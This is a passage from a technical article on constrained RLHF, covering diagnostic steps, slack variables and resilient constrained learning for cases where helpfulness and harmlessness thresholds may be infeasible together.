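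### A diagnostic sequence

A developer whose run has failed can start with the cheapest checks:

1. Have people write a good response to each test prompt without seeing the intent labels, and score these responses. If they meet both thresholds, at least one policy does too, and the question becomes whether this network can learn such a policy.
2. Sample many responses per prompt from the starting model, and use the scorers to select one. If the selected responses meet both thresholds on new prompts, the model and its selection procedure together already form an acceptable system, though an expensive one to run.
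3. Train the model to maximise each behaviour alone. If it can't reach the helpfulness threshold even without a harmlessness constraint, the two thresholds are not the main problem.
4. Sweep the harmlessness threshold from lenient to strict, and record the highest helpfulness at each level.
5. Repeat the sweep with different seeds, model sizes and KL penalties.

The second and fourth steps can share samples. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the helpfulness reward and c the cost. The researchers varied λ and recorded average reward and cost for Llama and Qwen models. The models exceeded the cost limit when λ was too small, and gave up more helpfulness than the limit required when λ was too large. The calibrated value was at the boundary between these outcomes.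 If a developer runs the same sweep and no λ gives acceptable averages for both behaviours, either the samples contain too few good responses or the scorers can't pick them out.

Maximising each behaviour separately shows how far the model can go in each direction, but not how strongly the two conflict. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the model trained only on reward had a 60.7% harmlessness win rate. This does not establish the positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness that the paper infers from it, because general improvements in quality can raise both at first, even if the two conflict later, when the model has little left to gain from better discrimination. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training for helpfulness alone raised average cost.

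The sweep also tests the optimiser. A stricter harmlessness threshold leaves fewer acceptable policies, so the highest possible helpfulness cannot rise as the threshold tightens. If a run with a stricter threshold is both safer and more helpful than one with a looser threshold, the looser run missed a better policy. Among the one-shot models that Zhang and colleagues trained, for example, the model for a requested safety improvement of 6 was safer and more helpful than the models for 3, 4 and 5.

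Developers should also consider random mixtures of the models they find, since a mixture can meet both thresholds on average even when no single model does.

Varying the set-up helps to locate the cause of a failure to meet the thresholds. If larger models do better, weak discrimination is a likely explanation. If a lower β helps, the KL penalty was too strong. Large differences between seeds suggest a problem with the optimiser. If no change improves the best results, the developer should re-examine the definitions, the scale of the scores and the requests.

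Repeated failures do not prove that the thresholds cannot all be met. If a method finds an acceptable model in 20% of runs, ten independent runs will all fail 10.7% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A method with a systematic flaw could fail on every seed, so trying a different training algorithm is more informative than running ten more seeds.

### Slack as a measure of the conflict

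Slack is the amount uᵢ by which a developer loosens each threshold θᵢ, so that the requirement becomes vᵢ ≥ θᵢ − uᵢ. Any set of thresholds becomes feasible with enough slack, and the smallest amount needed measures how far the original thresholds are from being feasible. In the toy example with 90% thresholds, the smallest equal slack is 5.9 points each, which lowers both thresholds to 84.1%.

The two thresholds need not have equal slack. Suppose the developer minimises u_H² + 4u_S², where u_H is the slack on helpfulness and u_S the slack on harmlessness. The best compromise is then 9.2 points of slack on helpfulness and 3.0 points on harmlessness. If the developer instead keeps the harmlessness threshold at 90%, with no slack, helpfulness needs 13.6 points of slack.

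Linear programmers use the same idea to test feasibility. They first solve an auxiliary problem that minimises the total violation of the constraints, and if that minimum is above zero, the original constraints are infeasible. Applegate and colleagues avoid solving this extra problem because it would roughly double the work. A developer could train a language model to minimise total slack in the same way, but a positive result would not prove infeasibility, because the run may not have found the smallest possible slack.

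### Relaxing thresholds at a price

Resilient constrained learning chooses the slack during training. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, subtract a price for slack from the main objective:

maximise v₀(π) − h(u) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ − uᵢ and uᵢ ≥ 0

The developer chooses a function h that penalizes loosening the thresholds. At the best slack, loosening a threshold slightly further would increase h by as much as it improved the main objective. The threshold's multiplier is that improvement per unit of slack, so the slope of h equals the multiplier at the solution.

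The algorithm adds a slack update to the primal-dual cycle. Each slack increases while its multiplier is above the slope of h and decreases while it is below, and the multiplier responds to the violation that remains after subtracting the slack. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives that the slack settles at λ/c when the penalty h(u) is (c/2)u². *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses the method to relax limits on forecasting error, because if the limits are too strict, there may be no model that satisfies them.

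A multiplier no longer grows without limit when the thresholds are infeasible, because the slack absorbs the shortfall. But the method also relaxes feasible thresholds that are difficult to meet, so slack alone doesn't show that the thresholds conflict. In the toy example, maximising helpfulness with a 95% harmlessness threshold gives 63.9% helpfulness. With a penalty of 25u² on the slack u (c = 50), training would lower the threshold to 91.0% and reach 74.5% helpfulness.

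Raising the penalty on slack can show whether a threshold is difficult to meet or the pair cannot be met together, provided that training finds the optimum each time. The table compares this 95% threshold with the two 90% thresholds, which have no other objective. Slack is in percentage points.

| Price coefficient c | Slack, 95% harmlessness | Multiplier | Slack on each, 90% and 90% | Multiplier on each |
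|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 293 |

As the penalty coefficient on slack increases, the feasible threshold's slack shrinks towards zero and its multiplier levels off. For the infeasible pair, the slack stays the same and the multipliers grow in proportion to the coefficient. With a real network, a weak optimiser could also leave slack that a higher coefficient doesn't remove.

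Hounie and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. In one experiment, many clients trained a shared model without pooling their data, and the constraints kept each client's loss close to the average. The method loosened the constraints more for clients with more examples from rare classes, whose constraints were harder to meet. Compared rank by rank with ordinary constrained training, 77% to 94% of clients gained accuracy, by at most 4.8 points. The worst-affected client lost 23.3 points.

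The same behaviour could be dangerous in a language model. If harmful requests about one rare topic are the hardest to refuse, resilient training would loosen the threshold for that topic most, unless the developer sets a high penalty for loosening it. The penalty has to reflect the harm, and choosing it brings back some of the difficulty of choosing weights. If the penalty is linear in the amount of loosening, the method is equivalent to penalizing each violation at a fixed rate.

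### Experiments with infeasible thresholds

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extended the method to agents that make a sequence of decisions. Two of the experiments deliberately started with constraints that could not all be met. In the larger one, a simulated robot had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third. Training without slack produced a policy that never monitored the third area, while training with slack produced one that divided the robot's time among all three and earned a higher reward.

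The non-resilient policy neglected its main objective and still couldn't satisfy the constraints. Constrained RLHF could fail in the same way. But these environments were small and the algorithms had access to exact average rewards, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether slack would work as well for a language model.

A limited search of the literature found no study that trains a language model on thresholds chosen to be infeasible. Han's uncorrected over-refusal limit came close to such a test by accident, and its multiplier kept rising, as the theory predicts. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that some pairs of targets could not be met together, but they didn't prove this independently of training.

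A more direct test would build the conflict into the prompts. Researchers could make 30% of the benign requests identical to 30% of the harmful ones, so that a model that can only comply or refuse could reach at most 85% on both helpfulness and harmlessness at once. They could then train the same model once with both thresholds at 80% and once with both at 90%. Comparing the two runs would show whether rising multipliers and leftover slack distinguish thresholds that cannot both be met from those that are only difficult to meet.
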